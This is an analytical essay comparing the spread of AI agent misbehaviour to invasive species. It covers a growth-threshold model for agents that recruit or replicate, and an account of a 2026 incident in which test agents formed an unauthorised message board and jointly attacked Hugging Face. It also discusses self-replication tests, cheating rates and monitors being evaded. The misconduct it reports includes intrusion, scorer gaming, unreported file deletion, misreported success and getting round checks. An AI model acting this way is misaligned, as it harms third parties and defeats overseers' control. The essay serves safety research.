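*Ecology of AI Agents* (Crawley and Tanaka, 2026) models agents that pursue goals their developers did not intend and try to increase their numbers. They might start other agents on computing power obtained without permission, or recruit agents that are already running. They leave the population when they use up their budgets, lose access or get caught.

Suppose that each agent works alone. In every round it tries to add more agents, and succeeds with probability *q*. A success adds κ agents on average, while a share μ of all the agents drops out. A population of *N* agents then gains κ*qN* per round and loses μ*N*, so it grows only if

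*q* > μ/κ

Agents, like plants, spread only if gains exceed losses. If each success adds one agent and a fifth of the agents drop out each round, the success rate must exceed 20 per cent for their number to grow. At 10 per cent, the number falls whatever the starting number, since a hundred agents gain 10 and lose 20, and a thousand gain 100 and lose 200.

Collaboration changes this. In the second version of the model, all the agents work on one joint attempt per round, and a success adds κ agents for every member of the group. A larger group can try more approaches and share what it learns. Crawley and Tanaka treat the attempt as a search through branching options, in which each further step multiplies the number of paths to check. A group therefore has to grow by a constant factor to search one step deeper. If each extra step also solves a constant fraction of the cases that would otherwise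 fail, every doubling of the group cuts the failure rate by the same percentage. The chance of success is then

*p*(*N*) = 1 − (1 − *p*₀) × (*N*/*N*₀)^(−β)

where *p*₀ is the success rate of a tested group of *N*₀ agents, and β, the collaboration gain, measures how much extra members help.

In their example, 16 agents succeed 10 per cent of the time, the population needs 20 per cent to grow, and β is 0.035. Each doubling then cuts the failure rate by only 2.4 per cent. To bring failures down from 90 to 80 per cent takes nearly five doublings, which puts the threshold at

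16 × (0.90/0.80)^(1/0.035) ≈ 463 agents

The table assumes, as before, that κ is 1 and μ is 0.2.

| Agents | Chance of success | Average gain per round | Loss per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 10.0% | 1.6 | 3.2 |
| 64 | 14.3% | 9.1 | 12.8 |
| 256 | 18.3% | 47 | 51 |
| 463 | 20.0% | 93 | 93 |
| 10,000 | 28.2% | 2,800 | 2,000 |

In this strong Allee effect, smaller groups shrink and larger ones grow, even though no agent has become more capable. A laboratory that watched 16 of these agents dwindle could wrongly conclude that 1,000 would do the same. Crawley and Tanaka point out that OpenAI has run about 10,000 agents at once on a mathematics problem, while its published results for groups on cybersecurity-related tasks stop at 16. They recommend that developers increase group size gradually, in controlled environments, and measure how success changes.

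### What the threshold depends on

The model's two most important assumptions leave out checks that tighten as the group grows. It holds μ constant, so defenders catch the same share of a large group as of a small one, and it holds κ constant, so the agents never run short of computers, passwords or recruits. In the example, success rises by about two percentage points with each doubling of the group. If a larger group were easier to notice, and its share of losses rose by three points with each doubling, gains would never catch up with losses and there would be no threshold. Scarce resources would instead stop growth at some size above the threshold.

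The threshold is also very sensitive to the collaboration gain. Crawley and Tanaka estimated β from OpenAI's results for 1, 4 and 16 agents. On a test of exploiting known software flaws, β ranged from 0.025 to 0.069, depending on how much reasoning effort the agents used. With everything else in the example unchanged, the threshold falls from about 1,800 agents at the lowest β to about 90 at the highest. Many other curves would fit three points equally well, and the agents' task did not include adding more agents.

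Large groups may also waste effort. If useful work grows more slowly than the group, the threshold rises to 1,714 in one of the paper's variants. If a bottleneck limits the total useful work, the threshold is about 550. If agents increasingly get in each other's way, the population grows only when it has between 761 and 2,610 agents, and shrinks outside that range. In this case, lowering β from 0.035 to 0.033 would prevent growth at any size.

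The equation also tracks only the average outcome, while a joint attempt succeeds or fails for the whole group. With the figures in the table, a success multiplies the group by 1.8 and a failure by 0.8. At 463 agents, the average stays level only because a few lucky groups grow enormously. A typical group shrinks by about 6 per cent a round, like an animal population whose good years do not make up for its bad ones. A typical group grows only if the success rate exceeds 27.5 per cent, which takes about 7,800 agents. The two thresholds are closer together if each round adds and removes only a few per cent of the group.

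The figure of 463 is therefore an illustration, and Crawley and Tanaka say that their model does not establish whether present systems are near a threshold. Under the model, finding out would require measuring how success changes with the number of agents, how many agents each success adds, and how quickly agents drop out.

### Twelve hundred agents on a message board

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit flaws in software. It launched tens of thousands of agents, and most of the later attackers ran on an internal research model. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone and without internet access. Late on 8 July, an agent stuck on its task left a request for help where other agents could read it, and that location became a shared message board.

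*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the most detailed counts. The investigators, from the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research, examined OpenAI's records without payment. The number of agents that had posted on the board reached 53 within three hours and 76 within six. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had taken part and sent more than 70,000 messages and files.

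On 11 July the agents on the board turned to attacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The share of active agents taking part rose from about 20 per cent to over 90 per cent of the 533 then on the board. About 700 agents joined the attack in all. Early the next morning many of them, including the attack's main coordinators, stopped running at the same time, probably because something outside the group ended their runs. Activity had already fallen sharply when Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July.

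Participation jumped on 11 July after an agent reported a breakthrough and hundreds of others left their projects to join. This is good evidence that one agent's success can attract others. The growth of the board is harder to interpret. Fifty-three agents posted in the first three hours but only 23 more in the next three, and many later members came from new batches that OpenAI launched on 10 and 11 July. A rival board, set up about five hours before the main one, never became nearly as popular.

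The agents joined mainly because they hoped to learn how OpenAI would score their answers. They had already worked out how to get correct answers by cheating, but believed that the scorer would check how they had got them. Among 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 cited getting information about the scorer or access to it as a reason, and 21 mentioned helping other agents. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two AI models that had taken part in the attack, sorted these reasons, and the investigators did not check its work in detail.

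The scorer made no such check, so the attack could not have raised anyone's score. The hope of a gain was enough, as it was for the people who sent machine-written stories to *Clarkesworld*. Premise 4 therefore needs widening to include expected gains that never arrive, which can spread a behaviour at least until those involved find out.

### Which checks were missing

OpenAI had unintentionally given many of the agents impossible tasks. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. These made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was nearly 50 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. Agents with larger reasoning budgets were also more likely to take part. An agent with an impossible task and a large budget had a long time to look for another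 way to pass, and the isolation that should have limited this search had failed.

OpenAI had also left out safeguards that it uses in its products. After the incident, it measured how often a model tried to break into computer systems outside its task. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the instructions and software surrounding the company's public models can reduce this tendency more than a hundredfold. This is the strongest evidence for a missing check, because it compares behaviour with and without one. The comparison resembles the experiment in which spraying helped a shrub only where its enemies were present.

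However, those safeguards are part of OpenAI's products, not of the training in which the behaviour formed. OpenAI had trained its models to work with other agents through an approved tool, and it thinks the habit of finding unapproved channels grew out of that training. Serious cases of unauthorised sharing then became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model. Premise 2 requires that something had limited the behaviour where it formed, but training reinforced it. The incident therefore fits the broad idea of a missing check, but not the narrower idea of release from a check.

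Premise 5, that people correct the problem more slowly than it grows, fits better. The first known message on an earlier board dates from 12 May, and an internal team noticed such activity later that month. On 27 June a security alert led staff to the board, but they decided the test did not need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In early July OpenAI rebuilt the affected system for other reasons, which wiped the board. Agents were communicating again within about 20 hours of the first new runs, because wiping the messages had not changed the model that produced them. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI did not learn of the breach until a week after it happened. The agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems little more than two days after founding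 the main board.

OpenAI had the means to stop the problem sooner but did not recognise it. It connected its agents to the attack on 20 July, stopped the test that day, and shut down the whole family of research models within days. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

### Planning or habit

The incident is poor evidence that simple heuristics can spread out of control without planning, and better evidence for worries about agents that plan. The agents divided the work, passed on notes and persuaded some members to risk failing their own tasks for the group's benefit. One coordinator sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active. Wijk and colleagues found that agents often acknowledged in their written reasoning that they were going beyond their task. A few refused to take part, and one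 vetoed a proposal to email the owner of a dataset because the email would have been manipulative. The agents considered consequences, including ethical ones, and most went ahead anyway.

Simpler dispositions may still have brought them to that point. OpenAI lists persistence on impossible tasks and a readiness to adopt other agents' goals among the causes. In one exchange, an agent hesitated over running unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, then continued after another agent posted "GO". Treating any confident message as permission is a useful heuristic in a team whose members all have authority to give instructions, but nobody on this board had that authority.

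An earlier episode is closer to what the argument predicts. On 4 July, before the main board existed, agents used an internal system so heavily that it went down. The outage was probably a side effect, since it would have hindered the agents too. Many of them were already misusing the system, but they could have overloaded it without planning to.

### A spreading practice and a growing population

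OpenAI had launched the agents that joined the board, so the attack grew by recruiting them, not by creating new ones. Crawley and Tanaka count recruitment as population growth and mention this incident as an example. This is reasonable for estimating what a group can do, since a recruit adds as much work as a new agent, but it obscures the limit on recruitment. Once a fifth of the agents on a board have joined an attack, participation among them can rise at most fivefold, however persuasive the messages are. Agents that could start others on new machines would not face that limit.

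Where agents run also affects how people can respond. OpenAI controlled the computers its agents ran on, so it could end the runs and block access to the model. If the agents had copied themselves onto other people's machines, somebody would have had to find and disable every copy.

A practice can outlast the agents that began it, because later agents can learn it from what earlier agents wrote before their runs ended. On 9 July one agent set up a personal mailbox on the board, which nobody used. Another had the same idea about five hours later, and by the next day other agents were copying it. Wijk and colleagues also found that agents which discovered the board after 13 July adopted a method of signing messages that earlier agents had introduced.

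Developers can also spread a behaviour through training. When training rewards a behaviour, the resulting model becomes more likely to repeat it, and so does every agent that runs on that model. The research model had learned to share information through unapproved channels, and OpenAI then launched large numbers of agents built on it. A behaviour can therefore multiply through a company's ordinary work, even if no agent copies itself or tries to spread.

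### Where tests of self-replication stand

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) defines self-replication as an agent setting up a complete, working copy of itself on other machines without human supervision. The copy needs the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and the software that runs it. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) notes that exact copying of the weights produces no variation, so agents that spread this way multiply without evolving.

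Early tests examined the steps of self-replication separately. *RepliBench*, a set of 86 tasks from 2025, covers obtaining resources, getting a model's weights out of a protected system, setting up a copy and keeping it running. The five leading models that its developers tested could complete many of these steps but struggled with identity checks and with setting up lasting copies, and they did not then pose a credible threat of self-replication. The UK AI Security Institute, which runs the tests, reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that several of these abilities had improved by late 2025, though only in controlled and simplified settings. The institute treats failure on the tasks as evidence that a model probably cannot replicate, but it does not treat success on all of them as proof that a model can.

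By May 2026 models could complete the whole sequence under test conditions. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), researchers gave models access to deliberately vulnerable servers. Several models that anyone can download broke in and set up working copies of themselves, which then did the same on other servers. Success rates varied widely between models, but some of the downloadable ones did better than leading companies' previous-generation models.

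These experiments show reproduction but not establishment, the ecologists' term for a population sustaining itself. In the terms of Crawley and Tanaka's model, they measure the success rate *q* but not the loss rate μ. If nobody is looking for the copies, μ is close to zero, and almost any success rate above zero makes the population grow. On real networks, however, owners patch their software, notice unexplained bills for computing power and shut machines down. A model that adds one copy in half of its attempts would still die out if defenders removed 60 per cent of the copies in each round.

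Some tests now include such losses. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* describes a scenario in which an automated process periodically shuts down some of an agent's services to reclaim computing power. This is still easier to withstand than a defender who searches for copies and learns from each one, because the process does not adapt to the agent.

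## Where AI differs from an invading species

In the tests of self-replication, models copied themselves onto servers that researchers had deliberately left vulnerable. Outside such tests, AI systems spread mainly because people choose to run them, whereas toads breed whether or not people want them to. This is one of seven differences that affect how likely a behaviour is to spread out of control. Some make it more likely and others less.

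### People decide how many copies run

An AI product can decline if it becomes less profitable to use, whereas wild rabbits spread regardless of whether they are profitable to own. In the growth equation, the product's gains are customers who adopt it, and its losses are customers who drop it. Suppose software that writes appeals adds 10 per cent to its users each month and loses 4 per cent. Its growth rate is 0.06 a month, and its use doubles in about a year. If the offices that hear appeals start charging a fee, gains might fall to 5 per cent and losses rise to 9 per cent. The growth rate is then −0.04 a month, and use halves in about 17 months.

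Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, describes current AI as persisting without descent. Developers retrain and update a system, and its improvements carry over to the next version, but the system has no offspring.

Hendrycks would reply that competition leaves companies little choice, because those that refuse a profitable system lose business to those that adopt it. This reply is strongest where the harm falls on someone other than the customer. An agent that deletes its owner's files will soon lose that customer, but appeals software may win money for the applicants who pay for it while swamping the office that handles their appeals. Demand can therefore speed up the spread of behaviours that hurt other people, even though it can reverse the spread of those that hurt buyers.

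Demand also stops mattering once something can multiply without customers. Queensland's sugar growers wanted the cane toad and imported it, but their later disappointment did not reduce its numbers. Rainey's biological example is transmissible cancer. In dogs, Tasmanian devils and some shellfish, cells that began as part of one animal's body now pass from animal to animal as separate lineages. AI systems would similarly stop depending on customers if they could obtain computing power without anyone paying for them. As long as they do depend on customers, runaway growth in their numbers is less likely.

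A behaviour can still spread among agents that people have already deployed. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents and found that seeing a teammate cheat was enough to make agents cheat. In networks of 256 agents, 44 per cent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest.

Describing AI in biological terms can obscure the part that people play. *Darwin in the machine* (Nugen, 2025) examines the language of evolution in evolutionary computing, artificial life and research on existential risk. Nugen argues that this language encourages people to imagine AI systems as separate, autonomous beings, and that researchers need to consider how far such analogies hold.

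Comparing AI to an invasive species can obscure human responsibility. Saying that an agent "invaded" an office leaves out the company that trained it, the company that sold it and the manager who let it run for 2,000 steps without review. Each of them could have acted differently, and a court can hold them to account, which it cannot do with an invasive species. Treating the behaviour as the invader, instead of the AI system, avoids some of this problem, but only if the writer also names whoever deployed the system.

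### Developers can retrain or withdraw a model

Nobody can recall the cane toad or change its diet, but a developer can withdraw a model, as OpenAI did after the attack on Hugging Face, or train the next version to behave differently.

The best evidence that training matters is how much models differ. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It records how often agents built on 20 models cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Gray Swan tests each model in 25 scenarios and repeats every variant five times. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in shared storage deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using, and did not report the deletion.

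| Model | Share of runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
| Four models with published weights | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

The highest cheating rate, 62.8 per cent, is nearly 80 times the lowest, 0.8 per cent, and chance can't explain a gap that large. Small differences in rank mean little because the estimates are imprecise. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5, for example, is 1.2 to 7.8 per cent. Anthropic's rate fell from 14.1 per cent with Opus 5 to 4.1 per cent with Opus 5.5, which suggests that a developer can reduce cheating from one version to the next. The two models may differ in other ways too, so the fall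 doesn't cleanly measure the effect of safety training.

More capable models do not seem to cheat more. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports no clear trend with capability in the institute's cybersecurity tests, and attributes much of the variation to how developers train their models. But every model the institute tested tried to cheat at least some of the time. Severe cases also occur in ordinary use, though less often. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real coding-agent sessions. The agent seriously misrepresented its success in about 2 per cent of them and evaded monitoring in about the same share.

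A low rate of misbehaviour on one test is reassuring only if the good behaviour carries over to new situations. In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to behave well in ethical dilemmas that closely resembled a test of misbehaviour. Scores on that test improved, but scores on separate audits did not. Such training can make matters worse in one respect, because the test can no longer be used to detect the remaining problem. Training on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should act and why, and on stories about AIs behaving admirably carried over better, even though this material looked nothing like the test.

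Other results are just as mixed. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes training models on documents about well-behaved or badly behaved AI before the final stages of training. This changed the models' behaviour in situations close to those in the documents, but made no detectable difference in tests where the models worked as agents. In another OpenAI study, rewarding models for beneficial traits in realistic conversations improved seemingly unrelated behaviour and made the models harder to steer towards harm.

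One explanation is that training generalizes further when a model first learns the reasons for a behaviour. Researchers at Anthropic taught two models different accounts of the values behind a set of cheese preferences, then trained both identically on those preferences. Each model applied the values it had been taught to unrelated subjects such as art and transport. But OpenAI's unsuccessful training also used documents, so written explanations are evidently not enough. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly".

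Retraining therefore makes runaway spread less likely, but nobody can yet predict by how much in a new setting. It helps least when a model's weights are published, because people who have downloaded the old version can keep running it after the developer releases a better one. In this respect, a published model resembles an introduced species much more than a model that stays on its developer's computers does.

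### Institutions can respond in weeks

People can write a new rule in weeks, whereas Guam's birds would have needed many generations to evolve a defence against the brown tree snake. The 2010 stock market "flash crash" shows how much this speed helps, although the program involved was a simple selling rule, not AI.

CNNMoney's *SEC CFTC flash crash* (2010) reports that worries about European debt had already put American markets under stress on 6 May 2010. That afternoon a large investor set out to sell 75,000 E-Minis, contracts whose value follows the S&P 500 index of American shares. Posner's *SEC/CFTC Report on Market Crash* values them at $4.1 billion and identifies the investor as Waddell & Reed, a fund company. The investor could have used a broker or managed the sale itself. Instead, according to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, it used a program that sold at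 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

The program followed the heuristic that high volume usually means plenty of buyers, so a large seller can trade faster without moving the price much. Because it was selling at 9 per cent of volume, about 830,000 contracts had to change hands before the sale was complete. Over five hours, the usual time for a sale of this size, that would have been about 2,800 contracts a minute. On 6 May it took 20 minutes, or about 42,000 contracts a minute.

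Much of that volume came from high-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, rather than from new buyers. These traders bought the first contracts sold, then began selling as well. At one point they traded more than 27,000 contracts in 14 seconds but ended up holding only about 200 more, because they were mostly passing the same contracts to one another. This raised the volume, which made the program sell faster. The price of the E-Mini fell by more than 5 per cent in under five minutes.

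The futures exchange already had an automatic check for this. At 2.45 p.m. it paused trading in the E-Mini for five seconds. Buyers returned and the price began to recover, even though the selling program was still running. But the pause applied only to that market. *Crash Cart* (Chilton, 2010), a statement by a member of the commission that regulates futures, describes how traders who profit from price differences between markets had moved to other venues, causing widespread disruption within minutes. At its lowest, the Dow Jones average of leading shares was down nearly 990 points, or 9.1 per cent, but it recovered most of this before the close.

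Regulators published preliminary findings 12 days after the crash and final ones on 30 September, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* (2010). In June, before the final findings came out, they approved a trial rule that stopped trading for five minutes in any S&P 500 share whose price had moved by 10 per cent within five minutes. They also proposed a complete record of orders across all markets. Daly, in *The Telltale Trade*, thought regulators could do little more.

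The halts took five weeks to introduce, but firms did not begin reporting to the new record until 2020. The causes of the crash remained in dispute. In 2015 American prosecutors charged a British trader, Navinder Sarao, and said his fake orders had contributed to it. Regulators could act before anyone had settled the cause because the halts stop any very fast price move, whatever its cause. Like a generalist enemy, such a check also affects more than its target. On one day in August 2015, a later version of the rule halted trading almost 1,300 times, mostly in investment funds, which made those funds harder to price.

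The crash took minutes, so no committee could have stopped it. The five weeks were spent designing a check that could act without waiting for a human decision. How far a behaviour spreads while such a check is being designed depends on its growth rate. In five weeks, a behaviour that doubles every month grows to a little over twice its size, and one that doubles every week grows 32-fold. One that doubles every day would reach every institution it could spread to long before the five weeks ended.

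Work on countermeasures also tends to begin only after visible harm. Anthropic reported on 30 July 2026 that its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes changes the company made within about a month, and attributes the incidents partly to motivated reasoning and to the models' willingness to take harmful actions for the sake of a narrow task. Anthropic had already described both tendencies in reports on earlier models. Designing countermeasures quickly makes a runaway behaviour less likely to last, but does little to prevent the first outbreak.

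### AI can be the enemy as well as the invader

The search for an insect to control Australia's prickly pears took years. AI can produce some countermeasures to AI failures far more quickly. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave AI agents ten known failures to fix, including deception, flattery and giving in to attempts to bypass safeguards. Working on one failure at a time, each agent searched the literature, proposed a training method, trained a model for about 30 minutes and used the results on public tests to improve the method.

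The best methods significantly reduced all ten failures. They also worked on tests the agents had not used and on models up to 4.7 times as large. The 28 experienced researchers who tried the same problems, with up to eight hours each, did worse. Starting the agents from the researchers' ideas did not help.

The agents could measure their progress because all ten failures already had public tests, but no test exists for a behaviour that nobody has noticed. AI can help people notice such behaviour, and AISI used an AI monitor to search its records for cheating. The institute refined the monitor several times and checked it against known examples, but still treats its counts as minimums. It found that asking the models could not replace the monitor, because they described their own cheating as wrong less than half the time.

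Monitoring may also become harder. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. A monitor that reads a model's written reasoning is less useful if the important steps are missing from it. Lindsey's team is working on methods that inspect a model's internal activity directly.

A cheat can spread even if a monitor catches it. In Vaid's experiments, most agents copied a cheat labelled "rejected", and 34 per cent cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected a cheat. Other agents could still see from the rejected work how to cheat. A reviewer would need to hide cheats from other agents as well as reject them.

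An AI monitor has an advantage over a biological enemy because a company can run as many copies as it will pay for from the first day, whereas the Cactoblastis moth could become numerous only by eating cactus. But the company can also cut that budget after a few quiet months, when a rare behaviour may be starting to spread. Overall, monitoring makes runaway spread less likely, mainly for behaviours that someone has already described well enough to test for.

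### AI learns from human writing

AI systems learn from human writing, including laws, complaints and official letters, so an AI-written appeal is a familiar kind of document to the office that receives it. The office's existing defences against people, such as requiring evidence or a second signature, should work to some extent against AI too. This is a reason to think that institutions are better prepared for AI than Guam's birds were for the brown tree snake.

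Familiarity can also help a newcomer. Close relatives of the resident plants may be well suited to a place, but they also face competitors and enemies adapted to plants like them. Darwin wrote in *On the Origin of Species* that one might expect introduced plants to succeed where their relatives already grow. Yet in a manual of plants of the northern United States, 100 of the 162 groups (genera) with naturalised species had no native members there. Darwin took this as a sign that plants unlike the residents had an advantage.

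Both effects are plausible for AI. A system that had never been trained on official forms would fill them in badly and fail, while one trained on thousands of successful appeals can use the arguments that worked and the exceptions people have exploited. But the officials who review its appeals may have seen all of those arguments before.

Neither effect restores the effort that used to limit how many appeals people wrote. *Clarkesworld*'s editor had dealt with plagiarised stories for years, but the magazine still had to close submissions for a few weeks when machine-written stories flooded in. Learning from human writing makes completely unfamiliar behaviour less likely, but it probably changes the risk of a flood very little.

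### One model can enter many institutions at once

Introduced species usually start as small, separate populations, and many die out through bad luck. A new AI model may run in thousands of offices within days of its release, so it skips the stage at which most introductions fail. Any flaw in the model is also present in all of those offices.

Suppose 1,000 offices each have a 2 per cent chance of a serious failure in a given year. If the failures are independent, about 20 offices fail in a typical year, and a year with more than 40 failures occurs less than once in 10,000 years. If instead all the offices use the same AI model, and a single flaw would make them all fail together, no offices fail in 98 per cent of years and all 1,000 fail in the other 2 per cent. The average is still 20 a year, but when all the offices fail at once, none can take over some of the work, as the other 980 could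 if only 20 failed.

Using several models would reduce this risk. If the offices were split evenly among ten models with unrelated flaws, one flaw would affect 100 offices. The range of cheating rates in Gray Swan's tracker suggests that models differ, and AISI found that the ways they cheat also vary widely. But their flaws are unlikely to be completely unrelated, because developers train on much of the same text and use similar methods.

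The flash crash shows that different systems can also fail together if they are connected. The trading firms ran different programs, but each responded to prices and volumes that the others had helped create.

When many offices use the same model, its flaws are easier to correct, at least if the developer runs it. A weed growing in 1,000 places has to be treated in each one, while a single update to a hosted model can reach every office that uses it. If the weights are published, a flaw can appear everywhere at once, but each user has to install the correction. A shared model therefore makes a large, sudden failure more likely, and it makes a long failure less likely only if someone can update every copy.

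### AI systems can reason about a check

Rabbits became more resistant to the myxoma virus only because the most vulnerable died, and this took years. *Evolving AI* (2026), an essay on the *PNAS* paper about AI systems that could evolve, argues that such a system could work out for itself how to get around a control instead of waiting for a lucky mutation.

AI agents already look for another way when one is blocked. AISI gave a model a task that a configuration error had made impossible. The model even ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's own systems, which set off a security alert. OpenAI's agents went back to sharing messages after the company wiped their board.

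The same abilities let people check an agent by telling it what not to do, which has no equivalent in ecology. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions. The strictest set, which listed the forbidden actions and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, cut the rate of cheating from 33.0 to 8.5 per cent. But eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, four models cheated more under some of the warnings, and some of the remaining cheating shifted to a different method.

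A model that reasons about a check can decide to respect it or to get round it. AISI found that some models considered whether an action would be cheating and then held back, while others went ahead. Where agents get round checks, runaway spread becomes more likely than the comparison with invasive species suggests. A plant that has escaped its old enemies tends to acquire new ones over decades, but a group of agents may get round a check within hours of encountering it and share the method with agents that have never encountered it.

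An agent that can look for ways around a limit is no longer following a fixed rule, so evidence about simple heuristics is a poor guide to its behavior. A retry limit that stops an agent with a habit of repeating requests may not stop one that can open a second account. To find out, a developer has to test the limit on agents that know about it and have hours to look for a way around it.
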